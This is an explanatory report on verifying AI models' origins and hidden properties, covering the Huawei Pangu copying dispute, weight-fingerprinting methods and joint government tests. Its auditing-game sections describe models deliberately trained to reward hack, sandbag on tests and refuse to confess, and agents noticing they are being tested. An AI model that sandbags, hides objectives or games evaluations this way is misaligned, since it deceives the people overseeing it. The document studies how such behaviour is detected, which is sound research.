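On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of a language model called Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5-14B, an open-weight model made by its competitor Alibaba. Anyone could download both models and check the claim, whereas in the Salisbury case Russia never got a sample. But no organisation had the job of examining the evidence, and nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as proof.

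### The accusation and the reply

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights, about five times as many as the Qwen model. It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A developer can make such a model by upcycling, which means copying the weights of a smaller, ordinary model into the larger one and continuing to train it. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had upcycled the Qwen model and then described Pangu Pro MoE in its technical report as trained from scratch.

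Upcycling is a recognised technique, and Alibaba uses it on its own models. The serious part of the charge was the false declaration, which would also concern an inspector.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The lab acknowledged that some basic components drew on the code of other open-source models and said that the source files carried the proper copyright notices, according to Zhang (2025), *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

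HonestAGI had cited one of those notices, which named Alibaba's Qwen team, as further evidence. The notice is weak evidence either way, because the code only runs the model, and a company can run its own weights with borrowed code or borrowed weights with its own code.

Reuters could not reach HonestAGI or learn who was behind it. The paper carries six names but no university or company. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The GitHub page then disappeared, although the analysis was still available in an internet archive, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Huawei had an obvious interest in denying the accusation, and Alibaba, the company that knew Qwen best, did not immediately respond to questions.

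### From billions of weights to a short profile

In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention uses four tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O. Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of each table's weights, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Repeating this for every layer produces four lists with one number per layer. For a model with 48 layers, this reduces billions of weights to 192 numbers.

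They then normalise each list by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which leaves only the pattern of rises and falls across the layers. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its list by interpolation. Finally they calculate the correlation between the two models' lists for each table, where 1 means the patterns have the same shape and 0 means there is no linear relation. The normalisation makes it possible to draw the curves on one chart, but it doesn't affect the score, because correlation ignores average and scale.

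Three invented models with four layers each show what the score can and cannot reveal.

| Layer | Spread in model A | Spread in model B | Spread in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Correlation with A | | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Model B is model A with every weight doubled, a crude disguise that the method detects. Model C is unrelated to A, but it still scores 0.85 because its spread grows from layer to layer, as A's mostly does. Real profiles have dozens of layers and more irregular shapes, so coincidences like this should be rarer, but finding out how much rarer requires testing real models.

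Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues find it especially telling that O matches best, because O usually changes most when training continues. This argument is odd, because if Pangu descended from Qwen, O should match worst.

Anyone with the two files can repeat the calculation and should get the same numbers, but the dispute lacked a neutral party to interpret the 0.927 result. zhangxinyue reports that commenters on Chinese forums argued that the spread of the weights is not enough to establish that two models are related.

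### What unrelated models score

Yoon and colleagues set no numerical threshold. They compare twelve models with one another, find that most pairs score between 0.3 and 0.7, and treat 0.927 as an outlier. They also calculate p-values, but these would normally test whether two lists are correlated at all, as many unrelated pairs are. The relevant probability is how likely two unrelated models are to reach 0.927, and estimating it requires many unrelated models.

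The paper has few comparison models. Besides Pangu, its main list contains nine models from Alibaba, three from Meta's Llama family and one other, OLMoE. The Alibaba models score between 0.4 and 0.9 with one another, so ordinary scores within one company can come close to Pangu's. None of the comparison models is a large mixture-of-experts model that a third company trained from scratch, which would have been the most useful control.

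Comparing a new model with many others also raises the odds of a false match. If unrelated models exceed the threshold for a match 1 per cent of the time, comparing the new model with eleven unrelated ones gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99¹¹), and comparing it with a hundred gives a 63 per cent chance. Yoon and colleagues do not explain how they came to suspect Qwen 2.5-14B in particular.

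The analysis did include documented descendants. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B and two community versions of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same profiles as their originals. The closest parallel to the alleged case was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba upcycled from a model with 1.8 billion weights. The paper describes that match as strong but gives no figure for it in the text.

Their additional check on the feed-forward weights, the part of each layer that upcycling turns into experts, is less convincing. Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B looked very similar there, whereas Qwen 2.5-14B and another Alibaba model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, did not. But Alibaba upcycled Qwen2-57B-A14B from Qwen2-7B, as Zhang and Goldstein (2025) note in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Comparing Qwen2-57B-A14B with Qwen2-7B would have shown whether feed-forward profiles stay similar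 after upcycling.

Other researchers have since tested the profile method on models of known parentage. They usually measure the share of real descendants that a test catches and the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), for example, the unrelated models are popular versions of other base models, so an error rate measured on them would not automatically apply to an unusual model like Pangu.

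On LeaFBench, a benchmark for tests of this kind, the profile method did very well in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Descendants caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How training would push the weights | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on test inputs | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Attention weights | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Standard-deviation profile | Spread of attention weights by layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
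| MDIR (their own method) | Orientation of the weights | 100% | 100% |

But the accuracy figures for such scores depend on calibrating a threshold on models whose parentage is known. LeaFBench has no upcycled or pruned models (pruning removes parts of a model), so it hardly tests the kind of derivation that HonestAGI alleged.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested the profile method on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models and reached a less favourable result. Pairs with a common base scored close to 1, typically 0.999. But the scores of unrelated models overlapped so much with those of different-sized models from the same series that the method could not reliably separate the two groups. The two findings are consistent, because the method can recognise close descendants even though a score somewhat below 1 is hard to interpret.

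Pangu's score falls in that ambiguous range. Chen and colleagues rescale their scores, so one can't place 0.927 exactly on their chart, but it is clearly lower than an ordinary fine-tuned model would get. Upcycling followed by long training might have lowered it, or Pangu and Qwen may never have been related. Taken alone, 0.927 was a good reason to examine Pangu more closely, but not to accuse Huawei of fabrication.

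Chen and colleagues propose a replacement called Trace, which separated the three groups much better. But Trace is nearly the same method as the attention profile, so a laboratory would gain little by using it to confirm a profile result. If the profile were misleading, Trace would probably be misleading too. Trace takes the square root of the sum of all squared weights in a table, layer by layer, and correlates the resulting lists. Weights usually average close to zero, so this is almost the standard deviation times a constant, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. The main difference is that Trace also includes three feed-forward tables, which Yoon and colleagues left out of their main score because upcycling can change them directly.

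### A test based on orientation

The MDIR method instead uses the orientation of a model's vocabulary weights. Each row of these weights can be treated as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the row has numbers. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting the rest of the network to match, leaves every output unchanged. Training therefore has almost no tendency to rotate it, and a model roughly keeps the orientation set by its random starting values. A model derived from another has its parent's orientation, while two models from separate random starts should have unrelated ones.

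Zhang and Goldstein take the tokens that two vocabularies share and calculate the rotation that best maps one model's rows onto the other's. For a parent and child, the best rotation is close to none at all. They allow for a reshuffling of the columns, because a copier could use that as a disguise. A match score c then measures how close the rotation comes to a pure reshuffling. With n columns, a perfect match gives c = n. The probability that unrelated models would score at least c is roughly

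p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n!, the number of possible reshufflings, corrects for having picked the best one. With 896 columns, n! is about 10²²⁵⁸, so the score must exceed about 102 for the result to be meaningful.

In one experiment, they took a small Qwen model, discarded its vocabulary rows, gave it a different tokenizer and continued training. This resembles the Pangu case, since Pangu's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also differs from Qwen's.

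| Further training (billion tokens) | Match score (maximum 896) | p-value | Columns matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The new rows started at zero and grew into the old orientation because the rest of the network still had it. The test missed the relationship at first because its correction was cautious, even though 110 columns already matched and only about one would match by chance.

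Twelve billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 13 trillion that Huawei claimed for Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein also applied the test to 25 real models and found every documented relationship, including those of two models that Alibaba had upcycled and two Llama models that Meta had pruned from a larger one. Adding random noise to the weights did not hide a relationship either. Even with enough noise to reduce two models to near-random answers on a knowledge test, the match score was still above 99 per cent of its maximum. Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of deliberate disguises might work.

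A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ assumes that unrelated models have uniformly random orientations, and it leaves out the chance that somebody downloaded the wrong file or made a programming mistake, so it can't be read as a laboratory's error rate. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if both started from the same random numbers, even if neither developer ever saw the other's weights. In a small experiment with two starting points and two datasets, models matched when they shared a starting point but not when they shared only the data. Two companies that used the same software, dimensions and default random seed could therefore in principle have models that look related, and an examiner has to rule this out by other means to avoid accusing an innocent developer.

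Observed errors give a more cautious limit. The ancestry tool modelDNA raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models, but by the rule of three its false alarm rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu Pro MoE among their 25 models. They list it under models of unclear origin, without naming a parent model, and write that their method is not designed to make direct accusations.

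### Parents, siblings and missing ancestors

A match score is the same in either order, so it cannot show which of two models was derived from the other. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method cannot yet work out family trees, for example which of two related models is closer to a third. In the Pangu case the order was clear because Qwen 2.5 had come out first. A laboratory looking for undeclared training would often lack such evidence. If two companies publish models with the same orientation but no public ancestor in common, both may have started from an undisclosed base model, or one may have copied the other before publication, and the match alone would not show which.

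The arrangement of a model's layers can be better evidence of its origin than a single score. SOLAR-10.7B's developers made it by enlarging Mistral-7B, and MDIR confirmed their report that it consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. An independent developer would have no reason to arrive at that arrangement. The arrangement also exposes a weakness of the profile method, whose interpolation assumes that a deeper model is an evenly stretched version of a shallower one.

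Chen and colleagues estimate how far a model has moved from its base by comparing the directions along which each weight matrix acts most strongly, focusing on those that have turned the most. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a standard dataset, its similarity to the original was 0.976, and with the whole dataset it was 0.889. Developers' own fine-tuning moves models much further, with similarity falling to 0.632 for the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B and 0.184 for one version of Qwen3-4B.

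This could help to put several versions of one model in order, but it doesn't directly measure time, since the method and the variety of the data also affect the result. It is also meant for models with the same architecture, which rules out a comparison like that of Pangu and Qwen. The broader family signal is more robust. In their tests, Trace still detected a common base after pruning, rounding the weights to save space, and merging. Merging combines the weights of several models, so a merged model can have two or more parents and doesn't fit a family tree that gives each model only one.

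A model's outputs can provide evidence that its weights cannot. In 2024, critics of a model called Llama3-V showed its link to a Chinese model, MiniCPM, by asking about rare characters from ancient oracle bones and their modern equivalents, which few other models would know. For this approach to work, the examiner must know something that only one developer taught its model. Ordinary questions are much less useful because models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

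### What a laboratory could have changed

A second laboratory that repeated the calculation would have caught only a corrupted file or a typing error. Examining the vocabulary rows or the outputs instead would have been more useful, because a fault in one kind of evidence is unlikely to affect the others.

Control models would have helped more. The examiners could have mixed Pangu with documented upcycled models and with mixture-of-experts models that other companies had trained from scratch, then checked whether the method sorted the known cases correctly. To show by the rule of three that fewer than 1 per cent of unrelated pairs reach 0.927, they would need about 300 independent pairs, none of which reached that figure. Twenty-five unrelated models yield 300 pairs, but each model appears in 24 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. There may not be enough separately trained large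 models in the world to establish a firm rate.

Coding the samples would have kept the examiners from adjusting the threshold to fit the suspect. One person could have calculated the profiles and passed them without names to another, who would have chosen a threshold before seeing the scores. With public models, this depends on the second person's honesty, because anyone can download the likely candidates and recognise their profiles. Even so, fixing the threshold in advance would have answered one criticism of the paper.

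Huawei also held evidence that no outsider could download. Staeves and colleagues list the records that training can leave behind, including intermediate checkpoints, error measurements and logs from rented hardware. The earliest checkpoint would have been particularly useful, because it should show no relationship to Qwen if Huawei trained Pangu from scratch. If Huawei upcycled Qwen, the relationship should be strongest in that checkpoint. A laboratory would also have to verify that the checkpoints lead to the published weights, since a company could fabricate them. Huawei had little reason to show such records to an anonymous group, but it might have shown them to a neutral laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The parts of Huawei's reply quoted in the press discuss chips, licences and architecture, none of which explains the correlation.

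A laboratory on the IAEA's model would also have limited its report to the measurement. Yoon and colleagues write that core contributors to Huawei's model probably knew of the misconduct, and speculate about the commercial pressure to show off the company's chips. Neither claim follows from the spread of attention weights. Leaving such claims out makes a result easier to accept for a party that dislikes its implications.

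One researcher from Huawei and one from Alibaba are among the more than 100 contributors to the second Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The document calls for tools to trace the origin of harmful open-weight models.

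## Known-answer audits and joint tests of AI models

Nobody in the Pangu dispute knew how often the profile method points to the wrong company, because nobody had tested it on enough models with a documented history. Researchers who look for other hidden properties of models have begun to run such trials. They train a secret into a model, give it to examiners and count how many find the secret, much as the organisers of NUSIMEP sent out discs of certified uranium. Separately, government institutes have run the same tests on the same models and compared their scores. Neither group was looking for undeclared training, but a forensic laboratory would face most of the same problems.

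### Finding a planted secret

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the results of an auditing game. They had trained a language model to reward hack, meaning to pursue high scores by means its developers would reject, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams examined the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

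Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. If every team had the same chance of succeeding, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would have done with a different secret. The game included no harmless model, so it did not test whether teams would wrongly flag one.

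In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to the game. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked on it with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

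To prove that a model was sandbagging, the red team had to show that it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, by a margin too large to be chance. A harmless model could have odd habits, but it could not score more than five points below the model it came from. These rules served the same purpose as the certificate that comes with a reference material. A referee enforced them and judged the blue team's report. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50 per cent confident that each harmless one was. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear enough.

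The blue team lost, although in the first phase it had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts of their test answers and examine their internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and accused all three harmless ones. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. It then judged two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing every model without examining any.

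The three false accusations are the more worrying result for a forensic laboratory, and they appeared only because the game included harmless models as blanks. Without these, the first phase would have been recorded as one success out of two. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models, including those from an earlier trial game, and a single blue team cannot provide an error rate.

### Fifty-six models and an AI examiner

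People cannot be tested on the same audit again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the examiner, a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools. The agent starts each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can use the same test to evaluate one tool after another.

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

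The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by giving them discreet answers to imitate or by also penalising confessions, which made the models more secretive. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method produced one model, for a total of 56.

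The examiner, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 investigations per tool.

| What the examiner had in addition to chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
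|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automatic batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automatic batches in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Automatic batches in which the model continues a prepared opening | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A method that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The method meant to make the models more honest did the most harm. It often led them to report faults they did not have, and the examiner wasted effort on these false leads. The Petri transcripts distracted the examiner in a similar way. Compared with investigations that did not use them, those that did asked the model about a third as many questions, and half used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri. Two laboratories that start with the same screening program could therefore miss the same faults.

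A forensic laboratory's main advantage over an ordinary user is that it has the model's weights, but here they helped little. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity, which require the weights, raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the more secretive models. The laboratory would do better if it also had the parent model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

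The second tool in the table is also relevant to undeclared training. When the examiner made one of the models write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. With this method, the examiner found that behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of the less secretive models, but it rarely did so using chat alone. The examiner had recovered a fact about the training data from the finished model, although the data were narrow and fairly recent.

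### How fair a planted secret is

The success rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the secret. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had weaker training in concealment, and 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training in concealment. The best tool found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the first group but was hardly better than chat in the second. It works by having a model continue raw text, which closely resembles training on documents, so its high score partly reflects how the test models were made. An examiner who qualifies on one kind of planted model could therefore fail on another.

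Planted secrets may generally be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops over a long training run may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues, whose red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, say that this kind may be harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident, because the model never has to reason about it in writing. They add that it may also be easier to remove by further training. Nobody can settle these questions yet, because that would require a set of models with natural faults that are already known.

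AuditBench is lenient in other ways. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so it cannot measure false alarms on models without one. An examiner who makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks, which is reasonable for a search but not for a report that accuses a company. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those models in the results, so the tuned tools' scores are probably a little high.

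AuditBench may be too harsh in one respect, because an examiner gets no credit for reporting a fault that Llama had before anyone planted a new one. When stray grains turned up in NUSIMEP-7, the organisers could check spare discs, but nobody has a complete list of Llama's faults.

These tests also become less useful once their models are published. Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs, which lets others check their work, but anybody can now look up the answers, and future examiners may even have encountered them in their own training. Taylor and colleagues have published their models as well. A laboratory that wanted to hide such a model among real cases would have to make a new one and keep it private until the test was over.

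### The institutes' joint tests

Joint testing by governments began with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

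*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, which American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out in October and November 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The institutes chose easy benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn anything new about the model.

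| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Their scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how the program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write. Correcting for these differences reduced the gap to 1.6 points.

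The agreement after the correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singapore corrected its figure after seeing the others'. In a proficiency test, the first figure would have counted. Finding the fault was still useful, and a laboratory working alone would have had no reason to look for it, since 89.9 per cent is a plausible score.

On SQuAD 2.0 the difference was deliberate. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The zeta score that NUSIMEP uses shows how much this matters. If the ± figures are standard uncertainties, the British and American results differ by

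(82.7 − 73.3) ÷ √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 18.8

which is far above the limit of 3. The stated uncertainties evidently left out the largest source of variation, the choice of prompt.

The American team measured roughly what the model can do with good instructions, and the British team measured what it does with plain ones, so neither institute was wrong. NAAIMES's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), now recommends always scoring answers the same way but varying the prompts and settings according to the aim. This is sensible for measuring ability, but it means that two laboratories need to agree on what they are measuring before anyone can say their results disagree.

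### Ten languages and a copyright problem

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The participants tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests equally well in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Australia reran the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

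This design standardised nearly everything, but it also meant that one institute produced most of the data, while the others mainly judged the answers. A third language model judged the answers first, and people then checked its verdicts. They disagreed with it in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judging model had wrongly accepted.

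The institutes counted the human verdict as correct whenever the two differed. They had no better standard, but the human judges were not fully reliable either. Most languages had only a few judges, and some changed their minds when they saw the same case again. Sometimes the right answer depended on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Nuclear laboratories don't have this problem, because the enrichment of a uranium grain is the same in every country.

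### Agents and faulty tests

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents in two parts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information and again ran the main tests. Agents passed when they behaved safely, for example by refusing a harmful task. The larger of the two models passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. Two language models acted as judges. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent.

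Having learned from the second exercise, the institutes this time kept the machine's verdicts off the sheets on which people recorded their own, so that people would not be influenced by them. This is a modest form of blinding, but it takes almost no extra work.

Some agents wrote as if they knew the situation was artificial. One made up personal data for a fake identity and added that it was important to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. Unlike a blind control sample, which only has to fool the laboratory, a test of a model's behaviour may also have to fool the model. A test that only compares weight files avoids this problem.

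UK AISI led the other part, on cybersecurity. Three members ran the tests, the European Union's AI Office, Britain and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All three tested two open models, starting from the same settings: ten attempts at each task, the same tools, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each institute then changed different settings to see their effects.

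The fixed starting point could have allowed a proper comparison between laboratories, but the main analysis pooled the results to study the settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and a higher temperature reduced the success of only one of the models. Because each institute changed different settings, it would also be hard to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the institute's own habits.

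Reading the transcripts turned up faults in the tests. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40 per cent of one model's failed cases and 13 per cent of the other's. Three institutes running the same faulty task would agree on a score that was too low. The institutes also used the same implementation of one benchmark, written by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so any mistake in it would have affected them all.

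The third exercise appears to be the latest. At its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network discussed how to evaluate agents and presented its guide, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) does not mention a fourth exercise. The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave or the interpretation of results, so it would not cover an audit for hidden objectives.

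### Both practices against the IAEA's

| | IAEA network | Auditing games | Joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the examiners know what they had? | No, the samples carry codes | No, but they knew it was a test | Yes |
| Did anyone know the right answer? | Yes, for control samples | Yes | For many single questions, but not for a model's overall score |
| Did the examiners have to qualify? | Yes, usually over two to five years | No | No known requirement |
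| Are results public by laboratory? | No | Yes | In the first exercise |
| Do rival states take part? | Yes | No | No |

In the joint tests, the institutes knew which models they were testing, but the public did not learn which was Model A and which was Model B. The IAEA uses codes for the opposite purpose, to keep its laboratories from knowing whose samples they are analysing. Hiding the models' identities from the public protects the developers from bad publicity but does not help keep the examiners impartial. In the second exercise, anyone could work out which model was which by rerunning the tests and comparing the scores, because the two names, the weights and the prompts are all public. One of the two models came from the French company Mistral, and France took part in the exercise. Nothing suggests that this influenced anyone's judgement, but the IAEA codes its samples partly to avoid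 such conflicts of interest.

An institute becomes a member because its government joins, and neither UK AISI nor the UK government mentions a technical admission test. The GSM8K comparison shows why one would be useful. Singapore's institute, which later ran most of the second exercise, had found the fault in its own procedure only by comparing its results with those of two other institutes.

The first exercise was more open than comparable ones in the nuclear field, which keep their participants anonymous. It published Singapore's first score under Singapore's name, next to the corrected one. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, the network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but not on how much to share when the methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. A forensic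 laboratory would face a similar question, since developers could use a full description of its tests to evade them.

The network's membership falls well short of the IAEA network's. Russia and China have laboratories in the IAEA network but no institute in this one. The United States is a member but has kept some distance since the first exercise. Vij and colleagues do not list it as a participant in the second, and it is the only member missing from UK AISI's list for the third. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for high standards of measurement.

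Any government might say that in private, but it would make the network's findings easier to dismiss. Chinese companies develop Qwen and DeepSeek. If the network reported that one of their models came from an undeclared training run, no Chinese institute would have examined the model alongside the other institutes.

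## Where copying weights differs from splitting a swipe

A Chinese institute and an American one can each download Qwen's weights independently, whereas with the IAEA's swipes and the Salisbury samples, a second laboratory could only work on what someone chose to send it. Other parts of the IAEA's design transfer less well to AI.

| | Swipe | Salisbury samples | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a second laboratory get the same thing? | No, sister cloths carry different grains | Nearly, in the case of blood | Yes, bit for bit |
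| Does analysis use it up? | Yes | Yes, in part | No |
| Why might two laboratories be wrong together? | Same reference material | Newspapers had reported the expected answer | Same file, programs and reference models |
| Does a code hide the origin? | Usually, for ordinary dust | Hardly | Hardly, since the structure and answers identify the model |
| Where does a known answer come from? | Certified uranium | A chemical that the OPCW added | Training records, if anyone kept them |
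| What could a thief do with it? | Nothing | Very little | Run the model |
| When can the suspect tamper with it? | Until the inspectors arrive | Until the experts arrive | Until publication |

### Exact copies

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing the last digit of one weight produces a different fingerprint. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so two laboratories with matching hashes can safely assume that they have the same file. This removes the sampling error that, in the earlier example, made two perfect laboratories disagree about sister cloths in 35 per cent of cases.

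Testing also doesn't use up a weights file, so a laboratory that distrusts a result can run the test again on the same file ten years later. By contrast, Venchiarutti, Stadelmann and colleagues (2021) used up samples when they measured how much uranium is in one of the particles that Jülich makes as reference material. The Joint Research Centre in Geel prepared ten samples for the IAEA's laboratory to check, and screening alone consumed two of them. In Geel's own measurements, the instrument heated each sample until nothing was left.

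A matching hash is much more informative than a mismatch. If somebody stores the same weights with fewer digits or saves them in a different file format, the hash changes although the model is practically the same. Hashes can therefore show that two laboratories started from the same evidence, but they cannot trace a model's ancestry. A publisher can also replace the file on its own page without notice, so several laboratories should record the hash on the day they download the file.

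Once two laboratories have the same file, repeating a fixed calculation, such as the attention profile from the Pangu dispute, would reveal little beyond a programming mistake or a mix-up of files. It would not reveal a flaw in the method.

*TokenPrint* (2026) includes a small measurement of how much software affects results. The method gives a model a fixed set of prompts, lists the tokens it considers most likely to come next, and compares the lists of two models. The score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When the same model ran on two independently written programs, which also stored its numbers with different precision, the score was 0.98 instead of 1. A laboratory that uses this method should treat 0.98 as a perfect match.

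### Why the same model gives different answers

Tests of a model's behaviour are less stable than tests of its weights. The most obvious cause is that a model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Examiners can remove this randomness by reusing a recorded seed, the number that starts the random generator, or by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token. The answers can still differ after either step.

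The remaining variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose it kept three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although their exact sum is zero.

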